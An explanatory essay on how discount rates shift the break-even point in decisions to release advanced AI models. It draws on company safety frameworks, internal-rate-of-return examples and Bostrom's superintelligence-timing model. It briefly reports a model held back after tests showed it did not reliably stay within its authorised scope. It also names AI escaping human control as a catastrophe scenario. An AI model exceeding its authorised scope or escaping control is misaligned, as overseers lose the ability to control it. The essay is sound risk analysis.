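# Discount rates in AI release decisions: how far the threshold moves, and why no rate is established

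## What is a release threshold, and where does a discount rate enter it?

After training an advanced AI system, a developer has to decide whether to release it, to whom and when. Release brings benefits, such as revenue, useful work and scientific results, and many of them start at once. It can also cause harm, and the worst harms under discussion are catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design, or an AI system escaping human control. Such a harm may come within months, after decades or never. Anyone weighing the benefits against the harms has to decide how much weight to give those that come later. Economists express that decision as a discount rate, which is the rate at which the weight of a benefit or harm falls with each year of delay.

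The alternative to release is restraint, which covers delay, limits on access and refusal to release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which, Reuters reported, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

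### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who write about AI release decisions use "threshold" in three senses, only one of which explicitly requires a discount rate.

A capability threshold is an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to strengthen its safeguards. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time. As a result, release required stronger safeguards but was not banned.

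A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may become before an activity has to stop or change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

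From here on, "release threshold" means the break-even point in a cost-benefit comparison, which is the value of some quantity, often the probability of catastrophe, at which release and restraint have equal net value. The comparison adds up benefits and harms from different years, so no one can calculate the threshold without first choosing how much weight to give each year.

A model can cross a capability threshold even when the risk from it is low. Anthropic has a capability threshold for automated research, which it considers met if AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's case that its models of July 2026 fell short of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had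 already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it now considered the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases that judgement on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. Crossing a capability threshold is thus a warning, but it does not establish how much harm to expect or when.

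Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds because they deal with harm directly. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts understand poorly why AI systems fail. Until the estimates improve, neither kind of threshold should settle a decision alone.

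### The arithmetic of a later harm

With continuous discounting at a rate ρ, a harm t years away has the weight e^(-ρt). At 7%, a harm 50 years away has the weight e^(-0.07 × 50) = e^(-3.5), or about 0.03. A loss of 100 units at that date counts as much as a loss of 3 units today. (Compounding once a year gives 3.4 units, a difference that rarely matters.)

The table applies the same calculation to three discount rates and adds the break-even probability of catastrophe for a simple release. The example assumes a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit today and a possible catastrophe that does 100 units of harm. Release breaks even when the probability of catastrophe, times 100, times the weight, equals 1.

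| Discount rate | Weight, harm in 5 years | Weight, harm in 50 years | Break-even probability, 5 years | Break-even probability, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 7% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 35% | 0.17 | 0.000000025 | 5.8% | none: release passes even if catastrophe is certain |

For a harm five years away, the choice between a 2% and a 7% discount rate matters little compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of the harm's probability. For a harm 50 years away, raising the rate from 2% to 7% multiplies the tolerable probability by twelve. At 35%, a catastrophe that distant has almost no effect on the calculation. These results assume that the benefit comes before the harm, and a different order can reverse the effect.

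Where might a rate come from? The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

ρ = δ + ηg

The first part, δ, is pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. A year of good life in 2126 counts as much as a year of good life now if δ is zero, but only a little over a third as much if δ is 1%.

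The second part, ηg, is the growth term, where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Someone with twice the income gains half as much from an extra dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. When consumption per person grows at rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at rate ηg, and adding pure time preference, δ, gives the discount rate. With δ at 1%, η at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 4%. If AI raised growth to 20% and nothing else changed, it would be 31%.

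That last figure needs caution because its growth term reflects the lower value of an extra unit of consumption to people who are already better off, so it suits money better than lives. A person killed by a catastrophe in 2070 does not lose less because the survivors are rich. If the catastrophe leaves people poorer than people are today, growth up to that date is negative, and the term gives their losses more weight.

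A rate from the Ramsey rule is a social rate, meaning that it weighs effects on everybody. A company's cost of capital is the return that investors demand before they put money into the firm. It includes compensation for the risk that the firm fails, and companies apply it to their own cash flows. A start-up whose investors want 35% a year may sensibly use 35% to choose between two products. Using that rate for a catastrophe would make the weight given to other people's later deaths depend on the return those investors want. The company's cash flows also include harm to outsiders only as far as the company expects to pay for it, and a company does not expect to pay much after a catastrophe that leaves no courts.

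The probability of the harm also depends on the length of the period considered. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The probability of a catastrophe over a whole period is 1 - e^(-H), where H is the total hazard over that period. A hazard of 1% a year gives H = 0.1 over ten years and a probability of 9.5%. Over 50 years, H is 0.5 and the probability is 39%. This is lower than 50% because the hazard in year 40 counts only if no catastrophe happened in the first 39 years.

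The hazard need not be constant. Suppose it stands at 2% a year for five years after release, while safeguards are immature, and at 0.1% for the next 45. Then H is 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 and the probability is 13.5%, most of it from the first five years. The single figure of 13.5% no longer contains that timing, and a discounted comparison needs it. At 7%, a 10% chance of losing 100 units in year 5 counts as a loss of 7 units; the same chance in year 50 counts as 0.3. (Some economists put the hazard into the discount rate itself, which raises problems of its own.)

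### Do limits on risk and capability hide a rate?

A risk threshold doesn't include ρ, but it needs a period within which the harm has to occur. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit AI, because companies plan by the year. But they also note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, in which case the harm would fall outside the period.

Such a window works as a harsh discount schedule, because it counts harm in month 11 in full and ignores harm in month 13. If harm arrives at a steady pace, counting only the first year gives the same total as counting every future year at a discount rate of 100%, because the weights e^(-ρt) add up to 1/ρ. A regulator can allow for steady harm by tightening the limit, and Koessler and colleagues hold that shorter periods call for stricter limits, but tightening does nothing about harm that begins only in year three. The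 developer could instead repeat the test every year. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can withdraw it, but a model whose weights have been published cannot be recalled.

The level of the limit can also imply a discount rate. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators most often choose a limit by copying other industries, though some look at the risks people already accept or compare costs with benefits. Many regulators use the same limit for individuals, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. In aviation, the passenger's benefit and any crash occur on the same flight, so a limit copied from aviation doesn't reflect any judgment about how to weigh harms that arrive decades after the benefit. Regulators have less of a common standard to copy for larger accidents. Limits for an event that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million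 per year down to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country.

Cost-benefit analysis requires a discount rate, and Koessler and colleagues think such analysis may be necessary for AI because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. They list the value of future generations among the moral judgements that make the analysis hard. Under a common compromise in other industries, operators must reduce risk above a certain level until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This also requires a rate when the operator pays now and the gain is a smaller chance of death over the following decades, because somebody has to weigh one against the other. Only a risk ceiling, a limit that applies whatever the benefits, needs no rate at all.

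A discount rate, if there is one, enters a capability threshold indirectly, through the level of risk the developer considers acceptable. Anthropic's early safety policy set capability levels and safeguards that were meant to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Deciding what is acceptable means deciding over what period and for whom, and those choices affect where the capability level is set. But a developer can also pick a capability simply because it looks dangerous. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was. A threshold chosen this way contains no discount rate, because it wasn't derived from an estimate of harm. It is also little help in deciding whether to withhold a model that exceeds it.

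### What the current frameworks use instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires something close to a break-even comparison. In each regular Risk Report, the company must explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks it has identified. The policy calls this a "risk-benefit determination", and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The policy sets no formula or common unit for the comparison, and no discount rate or other weight for later years. Anthropic's report of February 2026 has a separate section on the benefits of its work, and the headline claims about harm in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August are expressed in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". A comparison in words still puts some weight on later harm, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

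Anthropic's latest delays depend more on whether its safety and security work is adequate than on weighing costs against benefits. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait longer if that work has not progressed enough by then.

OpenAI's published test is also one of adequacy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the question for each is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The test doesn't use a discount rate because it doesn't weigh the remaining risk against a benefit. This may change, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the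 company was revising the framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk, a condition for continuing the company's most advanced training runs.

Google DeepMind comes closer to a risk threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares its wording for cyberattacks with OpenAI's. DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the same model could pass OpenAI's "High" mark, one level below Critical, without reaching DeepMind's. The phrase includes neither a discount rate nor a time period. The paper adds a period of one year by multiplying the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. The resulting harm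 per year is useful for comparing companies, but it doesn't show how to weigh harm this year against harm in a later year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, each developer is supposed to define when a risk is acceptable and use that definition to decide whether to proceed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a "systemic risk acceptance determination", with risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Since developers write their own criteria, they also choose how much weight to give later harm.

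## Does a higher discount rate favour release or restraint?

Whether a higher discount rate favours release or restraint depends on when the benefits and harms of release arrive. In the earlier example, all the benefit came today and the catastrophe came 50 years later, so a higher rate favoured release by shrinking the harm. If release does its damage at once and brings its benefits over decades, a higher rate favours restraint.

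The net value of release is its discounted benefits, measured against restraint, minus its discounted expected harms. A break-even rate is a discount rate at which the net value is zero. The examples below use illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real model, and a unit can be any fixed amount of welfare or money.

### The loss comes at release

Suppose release causes an expected loss of 25 units on the first day and then brings a benefit of 1 unit a year forever. The loss could be an irreversibility cost, a one-time expected loss that arises because nobody can undo the release. At a discount rate of ρ, the benefits are worth 1/ρ today, so the net value of release is 1/ρ - 25. The benefits are worth 50 units at a 2% rate, for a net value of 25, but only 20 units at 5%, for a net value of -5. Release breaks even at a rate of 1/25, or 4%, and has a positive net value only below that rate.

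Discounting doesn't shrink a loss that falls on the first day, so a higher rate reduces only the benefits. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the same condition in a model of publishing a system's weights, where release is better only if its net yearly gain exceeds the discount rate ρ times the added one-time loss. When the loss is immediate and the benefits come later, someone who cares a lot about later years should favour release more than someone who doesn't.

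Much depends on when the loss occurs. Publishing weights is irreversible from the first day, but an attack that it makes possible may come years later. If the 25 units are the expected harm of an attack in year ten, they need discounting too, and the net value becomes 1/ρ - 25e^(-10ρ), which is positive at every rate. An assessment that treats later harm as immediate can therefore favour restraint where the same figures, correctly dated, favour release.

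### The catastrophe comes late

Now suppose that release brings 1 unit a year for ten years, until better models replace this one, and an expected loss of 40 units in year 40. At 2%, the benefits are worth 9.1 units and the loss 18.0, so restraint is better. At 5%, the benefits are worth 7.9 and the loss 5.4, so release is better. The break-even rate is about 3.9%, and this time release is better only at higher rates.

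There is some reason to expect harm to come later than benefits. Revenue can start in the first month a model is in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, describes a danger that builds up with every month of use, because a model that runs longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions.

A higher discount rate favours release only if the harm tends to come later than the benefits. A danger that builds up with use does not by itself create that delay. If each month of use brings the same benefit and the same chance of a fixed loss, benefits and expected harm rise together, so discounting shrinks both in the same proportion and the better choice is the same at every rate. The harm would come later if, for example, building a weapon with a model's help took years, or if the danger grew while the benefits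 faded.

### Benefits on both sides of the catastrophe

Many releases would fit neither profile. Suppose that release yields 1 unit a year for ever and an expected loss of 60 units in year 20, which could be a 10% chance of losing 600. The benefits continue after the loss. The net value is

1/ρ - 60e^(-20ρ)

and the table splits it into its parts.

| Discount rate | Benefits before year 20 | Loss in year 20 | Benefits after year 20 | Net value | Better choice |
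|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.5 | -40.2 | 33.5 | +9.8 | release |
| 5% | 12.6 | -22.1 | 7.4 | -2.1 | restraint |
| 10% | 8.6 | -8.1 | 1.4 | +1.9 | release |

Release is the better choice at discount rates below about 3.1%, restraint is better between about 3.1% and 7.6%, and release is better again above that. At 2%, the catastrophe has a large present value, but the endless benefits after it are worth nearly as much, and the early benefits more than cover the difference. Raising the rate from 2% to 5% cuts the present value of the later benefits by more than three-quarters and that of the loss by less than half, so restraint becomes better. At 10%, everything from year 20 onwards has a small present value, so the benefits of the first two decades determine the result.

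An analyst who tested only 2% and 10% would get the same recommendation from both and might report that the decision doesn't depend on the rate, even though 5% would give the opposite recommendation.

The band of rates that favours restraint depends on the size of the loss. With an expected loss of 100 units instead of 60 it stretches from about 1.3% to 12.7%, and now the tests at 2% and 10% agree on restraint. If the expected loss is below about 54 units, the band disappears and release pays at every rate. (In general, a flow of b units a year for ever and a loss of L units in year T have two break-even rates when L is greater than 2.718 × b × T.)

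The low-rate case for release also depends on the benefits lasting. If they stop after 40 years, they total 40 units against a loss of 60, so restraint is better at every rate from zero to about 8.1%, and there is only one switch. Release is better at very low rates only if the benefits last more than 60 years. Few models will be in use that long. A medical discovery made with a model could still be saving lives by then, but if another laboratory would have made it three years later, only three years of its benefits count in favour of release.

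### What does a catastrophe that ends everything cost?

In the example with benefits on both sides, people go on enjoying the benefits after year 20. Human extinction would end those benefits and everything else of value to people, so the loss is the whole later stream. If each future year is worth 1 unit, that stream is worth 1/ρ units at a discount rate of ρ, which is 50 units at 2%, 20 at 5% and about 14 at 7%.

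The rate therefore matters even for a catastrophe that would come soon. If a catastrophe in year three destroys a fixed 50 units, the discounted loss is 47.1 units at 2% and 40.5 at 7%, so the rate makes little difference. If it ends everything, the loss is also 47.1 units at 2%, but only 11.6 at 7%, because the higher rate shrinks the value of the decades that would have followed.

When the risk is extinction, a higher discount rate favours release if release brings a single gain now. Suppose the gain is worth as much as one whole year, and release carries an immediate one-time probability p of ending everything. At a discount rate of ρ, the expected loss is p/ρ, so release breaks even when p equals ρ. The developer could accept a 2% chance of extinction at a 2% rate, and a 7% chance at a 7% rate. But the benefits of release may last as long as the future it puts at risk, and then a higher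 rate reduces the present value of both.

| What release does | Break-even danger at 2% | Break-even danger at 7% | A higher rate favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings a single gain worth one year, with a one-time danger | 2% | 7% | release |
| Makes every year from now on 10% better, with a one-time danger | 9.1% | 9.1% | neither |
| Makes every year after the first ten 10% better, with a one-time danger now | 7.6% | 4.7% | restraint |
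| Makes every year from now on 10% better, with a danger that never goes away | 0.2% a year | 0.7% a year | release |

Suppose release makes every year from now on 10% better but has a probability p of ending the future. It then multiplies the future's expected value by 1.1(1 - p). The discount rate ρ doesn't affect the choice, because the factor 1/ρ appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If the improvement starts only after ten years, a higher rate reduces its value by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of the future as a whole, so the highest acceptable p falls.

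The last row concerns a continuing hazard. Each year of use gains 0.1 units and carries a chance h of losing a future worth 1/ρ. The gain and the expected loss balance when h is 0.1 × ρ, so that is the highest tolerable hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses an illustrative hazard of 0.01 a month, or 0.12 a year. If that hazard never fell, it would be worth accepting only if release added 6 units a year at a discount rate of 2%, or 1.7 units a year at 7%. Even at the higher rate, release would have to make life almost three times as good as it would otherwise be.

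These results assume that every future year is worth the same before discounting. The choice of rate matters even more if the value of a year grows by 1% annually. The future is then worth 100 of today's years at a rate of 2%, twice the earlier figure, but only about 17 at 7%.

### Multiple internal rates of return

Economists have known for decades that one project can have several break-even discount rates, which they call internal rates of return. Companies often accept a project if its internal rate of return is higher than their cost of capital. This rule works for an ordinary investment, which costs money first and earns money afterwards, but it can fail when the yearly balance changes sign more than once.

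Touro Pressbooks' *Multiple IRRs* gives a short example. A project costs 1,600 dollars now, earns 10,000 after one year and costs another 10,000 after two. Its internal rates of return are 25% and 400%. A company whose capital costs 10% might accept the project because both rates are far higher, but it would lose 773 dollars in present value. The project is profitable only at discount rates between its two internal rates, while the release with benefits before and after the catastrophe was worthwhile only at rates outside its own two. They differ because the project runs cost, gain, cost, while the release runs gain, loss, gain. The number of break-even rates can't exceed the number of sign changes in the sequence, though it can be smaller.

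The closest precedent for an AI release comes from nature conservation. Porter (1982), in *The new approach to wilderness preservation through benefit-cost analysis*, considered development that permanently destroys wild land. He assumed that the benefits of development shrink over time as technology improves, while untouched nature becomes scarcer and more valuable. Such a project can fail at a high discount rate, because the later earnings don't repay the construction costs, and at a low one, because the growing loss of nature outweighs the benefits.

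Gudding and Skonhoft (2008), in *Utbygging og miljøkostnader. Krutilla etter 40 år*, showed that the same thing can happen when neither value changes, if the damage outlasts the benefits. Their example is a Norwegian wind farm on Smøla, whose turbines last about 20 years but whose roads and harm to sea eagles may last longer. If the irreversible damage costs 3 øre (hundredths of a krone) per kilowatt-hour, the farm pays only at discount rates between about 1% and 8%. If the damage costs much more than 6 øre, no discount rate makes the farm worthwhile. The official estimate of the environmental cost was 0.4 to 2 øre, while a survey of what people would pay to avoid it suggested 3 to 11, so the cost of the damage was at least as uncertain as the discount rate.

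A model with published weights could have a similar profile. The developer pays for testing and safeguards before release, the benefits fade as better models arrive, and the copies remain. Restraint would then be better at both low and high rates. The comparison is loose, because a copy's capacity for harm may also fade as defences improve and stronger models spread. Gudding and Skonhoft also found that the double switch disappears if the operator keeps replacing the turbines for ever, since the benefits then last as long as the damage. Their general conclusion, that one can't simply predict how a change in the discount rate will affect a project, also applies to release.

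A teaching case, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Multiple Internal Rates of Return for a Stadium Project*, shows how easily an analyst can miss a second internal rate of return. An intern tries 8% and 12%, finds that the net present value changes sign between them, and reports an internal rate of 9.85%. The intern's boss, using the same figures, finds another at 2%. The hypothetical stadium has a net present value of −$3.3 million at 1%, $4.4 million at 6% and −$0.3 million at 10%. An analyst who tested only 1% and 10% would reject the project, even though its net present value is positive at most rates in between.

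Some projects have no break-even rate. Magni (2013), in *The Internal-Rate-of-Return approach and the AIRR paradigm*, gives the example of paying 10 dollars now, receiving 30 after one year and paying 25 after two, which loses money at every discount rate. The choice of rate therefore does not affect whether to accept such a project, or whether to go ahead with a release whose net value has the same sign at every rate.

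Magni also reports a result by Hazen that helps explain why a higher discount rate can favour either release or restraint. An appraiser can use any one of a project's several internal rates of return and reach the right decision, after working out whether the project is on balance an investment or a loan. An investment is worthwhile if its internal rate is above the cost of capital, and a loan is worthwhile if its rate is below it. Release with early benefits and a late catastrophe resembles taking a loan, because the repayment comes later, and a higher discount rate makes a loan look better. Release with an immediate loss and lasting benefits resembles an investment, which looks worse at a higher rate. But the appraiser still needs a discount rate to tell whether a mixed project is an investment or a loan, and Magni keeps net present value as the test of whether the project is worth doing.

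### Does caring more about the future mean more restraint?

Low discount rates can favour projects that harm the environment, even though campaigners often call for low rates to protect it. The OECD's *Use of Discount Rates in the Estimation of the Costs of Inaction* (2007) points out that a rate of zero favours any project with large costs now and benefits later, including roads and long-lived coal-fired power stations.

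A higher discount rate favours release when all the benefits come before any of the harm, but it may not when the benefits last. One could argue that a low rate still favours restraint, because the worst catastrophes destroy the future itself, and anyone who values the future highly should accept very little risk of that. This is a strong argument against release for a small or short-lived gain, but it is weaker if release would permanently improve the future or protect it from other dangers, because a low rate raises the value of those gains too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models when to launch superintelligence and finds that discounting usually postpones the launch, though it can bring the launch forward if life afterwards would be much better.

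The answer can also depend on how widely the rate is applied. *Discounting ethics and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity* accepts that a high rate in a particular case generally leads to the loss of species and ecosystems, but warns that a low rate across the whole economy might encourage more investment and growth, along with more destruction. Data centres and training runs also require spending long before they bring returns. A low rate might hold one model back if it were used only in a release assessment, but it would favour building more models if all AI investors used it.

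## How much risk should people alive today accept, and how long should they wait?

In a working paper of February 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, would be best for people already alive. He leaves out people not yet born and questions he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds. The launch might kill everyone, but without it nearly everyone alive today will die of disease or old age within decades, which a superintelligence might prevent. All the inputs to his models are assumptions, so the results show how the best launch time depends on them but don't measure the actual risk.

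### Launch now or never

The simplest model allows only an immediate launch or none. Without a launch, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, so life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 - x) × 1,400 is more than 40. Bostrom concludes that a launch would raise the life expectancy of people alive today at any risk below 97%.

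That result counts the thirteenth century of a person's life as much as the next year. Bostrom doesn't write out a discounted version, but it needs only one more step. If people die at a constant yearly rate m and the discount rate is ρ, the life ahead of them is worth 1/(m + ρ) of today's years, because death and discounting both reduce the expected weight of each later year. With m0 = 1/40 before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after it, launch is better when the risk is below

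1 - (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ)

If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the fraction is half as large. Only the undiscounted 97% in the table is Bostrom's own result. The discounted rows apply the formula to his mortality rates.

| Discount rate | Value of ordinary life, in today's years | Value of life after launch | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk, later life twice as good |
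|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 66% |
| 7% | 11 | 14 | 26% | 63% |

A discount rate of 1.5% removes about 95% of the value of the 1,400-year life but less than 40% of the value of the ordinary one. With substantial discounting, the exact length of the longer life hardly matters. At 3%, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the acceptable risk only from 44% to 45%. Critics are right that the 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, but the discount rate affects the result far more.

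The gain in lifespan could also be much smaller. Bostrom considers a launch that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proves hard to treat. The break-even risk is then 33% without discounting and, by the same formula, 15% at a 3% discount rate.

In this now-or-never choice, a higher discount rate always favours restraint, however good later life might be. The same was true in the earlier example of a loss that comes at release.

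Bostrom's rates cover only pure time preference, because his mortality figures already include the chance of dying. He labels 1.5% low, 3% medium and 5% high for a sensitivity test, but he doesn't derive these rates from data. Three percent is a lot for pure time preference, since it gives a year of life in 2126 about a twentieth of the weight of a year now.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A developer can usually also wait while safety research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's model, waiting has a downside because about 170,000 people die every day, and those who die before the launch gain nothing from it. He assumes that the probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, then finds the delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life, with future years discounted in the cases that include a discount rate. The table shows some of his results for the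 case in which a year of life is equally good before and after launch.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, no discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | launch now | launch now | never launch | never launch |
| 50% | 1% | launch now | 3.0 years | 29.1 years | 55.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 49.7 years | 75.8 years | 102.5 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
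| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |

If research halves the risk every year, the discount rate is almost irrelevant, because a few years of waiting remove most of the danger whatever the rate. But if research removes only 1% of the risk a year, the best choice depends heavily on the rate. With a starting risk of 50%, it ranges from launching now to waiting more than half a century.

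The longest delays look more precise than they are. If people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live, only about 8% of them would survive a delay of 102.5 years, and at a 5% discount rate their remaining years would have almost no weight. At least for people alive today, a delay that long is close to a decision never to launch.

A reader who reimplemented the model reported a small error in the undiscounted table. It is probably the entry for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, where Bostrom lists a delay of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but his formula gives 31.4 years. An intermediate line in the appendix on discounting also has the wrong sign in an exponent, though the final formula is correct and reproduces his tables. Neither error changes his argument, but the wrong entry understates how long people should wait when the risk is high and progress is slow.

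### When another year of waiting stops paying

The delays come from comparing a launch now with one slightly later. Let q0 be the quality of a year of life before launch and q1 the quality of a year after it. A successful launch is then worth q1/(m1 + ρ), and every quantity below is a share of that value. Let p be the present risk and k the yearly rate at which research reduces it. At k = 10%, a risk of 20% falls by about two percentage points in the next year.

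- Waiting a year costs (m0 + ρ)(1 - p), because some people die before the launch and the rest benefit later.
- It makes the launch safer, which is worth kp.
- It also gives people a year of ordinary life before they face the danger, which is worth (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ).

Setting the cost equal to the two gains and solving for p gives the release threshold:

[(m0 + ρ) - (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (k + m0 + ρ)

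Bostrom's appendix on quality of life contains the same threshold in different notation. If safety research makes no progress, k is zero and the threshold becomes the now-or-never formula. The thresholds below use his mortality rates and k = 10%.

| Discount rate | Threshold, equal quality | Threshold, later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 20% |
| 1.5% | 17% | 23% |
| 3% | 16% | 26% |
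| 5% | 14% | 28% |
| 7% | 12% | 31% |

A higher discount rate lowers the threshold and so calls for more waiting if later life is as good as life now, but it raises the threshold and calls for an earlier launch if later life is twice as good. Bostrom says this reversal happens when the difference in quality is "sufficiently large", but doesn't say how large.

The cost and gains of one more year show why it happens. The amounts are percentages of the value of a successful launch.

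| Case | Cost of waiting a year | Gain in safety | Gain from a year of ordinary life | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, 18% risk, no discounting | 2.05 | 1.80 | 0.07 | launch |
| Equal quality, 18% risk, 3% rate | 4.51 | 1.80 | 3.07 | wait |
| Twice as good, 22% risk, no discounting | 1.95 | 2.20 | 0.04 | wait |
| Twice as good, 22% risk, 3% rate | 4.29 | 2.20 | 1.54 | launch |

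Discounting increases the loss from delay, because delay postpones everything that follows the launch. It also reduces the value of the long life ahead, so a safe year of ordinary life counts for more by comparison. Each percentage point on the discount rate adds 1 - p points to the loss from waiting and q0/q1 points to the gain, where p is the risk and q0/q1 is the quality of life before launch divided by the quality after. At a risk of about 20%, the loss rises by 0.8 points. The gain rises by a full point if quality is equal, which makes waiting more attractive, but by only half a point if later life is twice as good, which makes waiting less attractive.

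It follows that a higher rate favours an earlier launch whenever

q1/q0 - 1 > (m0 - m1)/k

For k = 10% the right-hand side is 0.24, so life after launch has to be about 1.24 times as good as life now before the direction changes. The discount rate doesn't appear in the condition, so the direction is the same at every rate. The required ratio depends heavily on the speed of safety research, falling from about 3.4 at k = 1% to about 1.05 at k = 50%.

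Bostrom's tables agree with this condition. (His "10% a year" is an annual drop, equal to a continuous rate of 10.5%, so his thresholds differ slightly from those above.) Take a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. As the discount rate rises from 1.5% to 5%, the best delay lengthens from 10.4 to 12.5 years if later life is only as good as life now, but shortens from 7.7 to 5.7 years if it is twice as good. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, making later life twice as good isn't enough to shorten the delay as the discount rate rises. From a starting risk of 80%, for example, the delay lengthens from 21.9 to 31.4 years. If later life is ten times as good, the delay does shorten. Bostrom gives 2.6 months at 3%, and his formula gives 4.1 years at 1.5% and no delay at 5%.

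Many people who expect a successful superintelligence to end disease and poverty would put the quality ratio well above 1.24. For them, impatience is a reason to hurry, unless they also think safety research is very slow. For someone who expects a longer life but not a much better one, the same discount rate is a reason to wait.

As the quality q1 grows without bound, the threshold approaches a limit of (m0 + ρ)/(k + m0 + ρ), which at k = 10% is 20% without discounting and 35% at a 3% discount rate. Even if the outcome were infinitely good, a 50% risk would therefore justify waiting, because research would raise the chance of reaching that outcome faster than deaths and discounting reduced its value.

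### What else changes the delay

Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though in the basic model taking that bet is as good as declining it. Bostrom therefore adds diminishing returns to years of life, using a value typical of health economics research. With a 3% discount rate, life after release twice as good, and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

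The assumption that safety improves at a steady pace is probably less realistic. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so in another version the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25% for one year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the system exists today, the best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. He assumes that progress slows at those same dates, so the length of the pause depends largely on his schedule. This version supports his advice to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, but nobody has measured how fast such research would go.

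The 40-year baseline is also open to question. Critics have objected that ordinary medical research might extend lives without superintelligence, and that Bostrom treats this as a side case instead of estimating its likelihood. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life to 80 years, the now-or-never limit would fall only from 97% to 94% without discounting, but from 44% to 28% at a 3% discount rate. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatment could postpone the best launch date considerably. In the extreme case, where life expectancy before launch already matches life expectancy after it (m0 = m1), any improvement in quality of life makes a higher discount rate favour an earlier launch.

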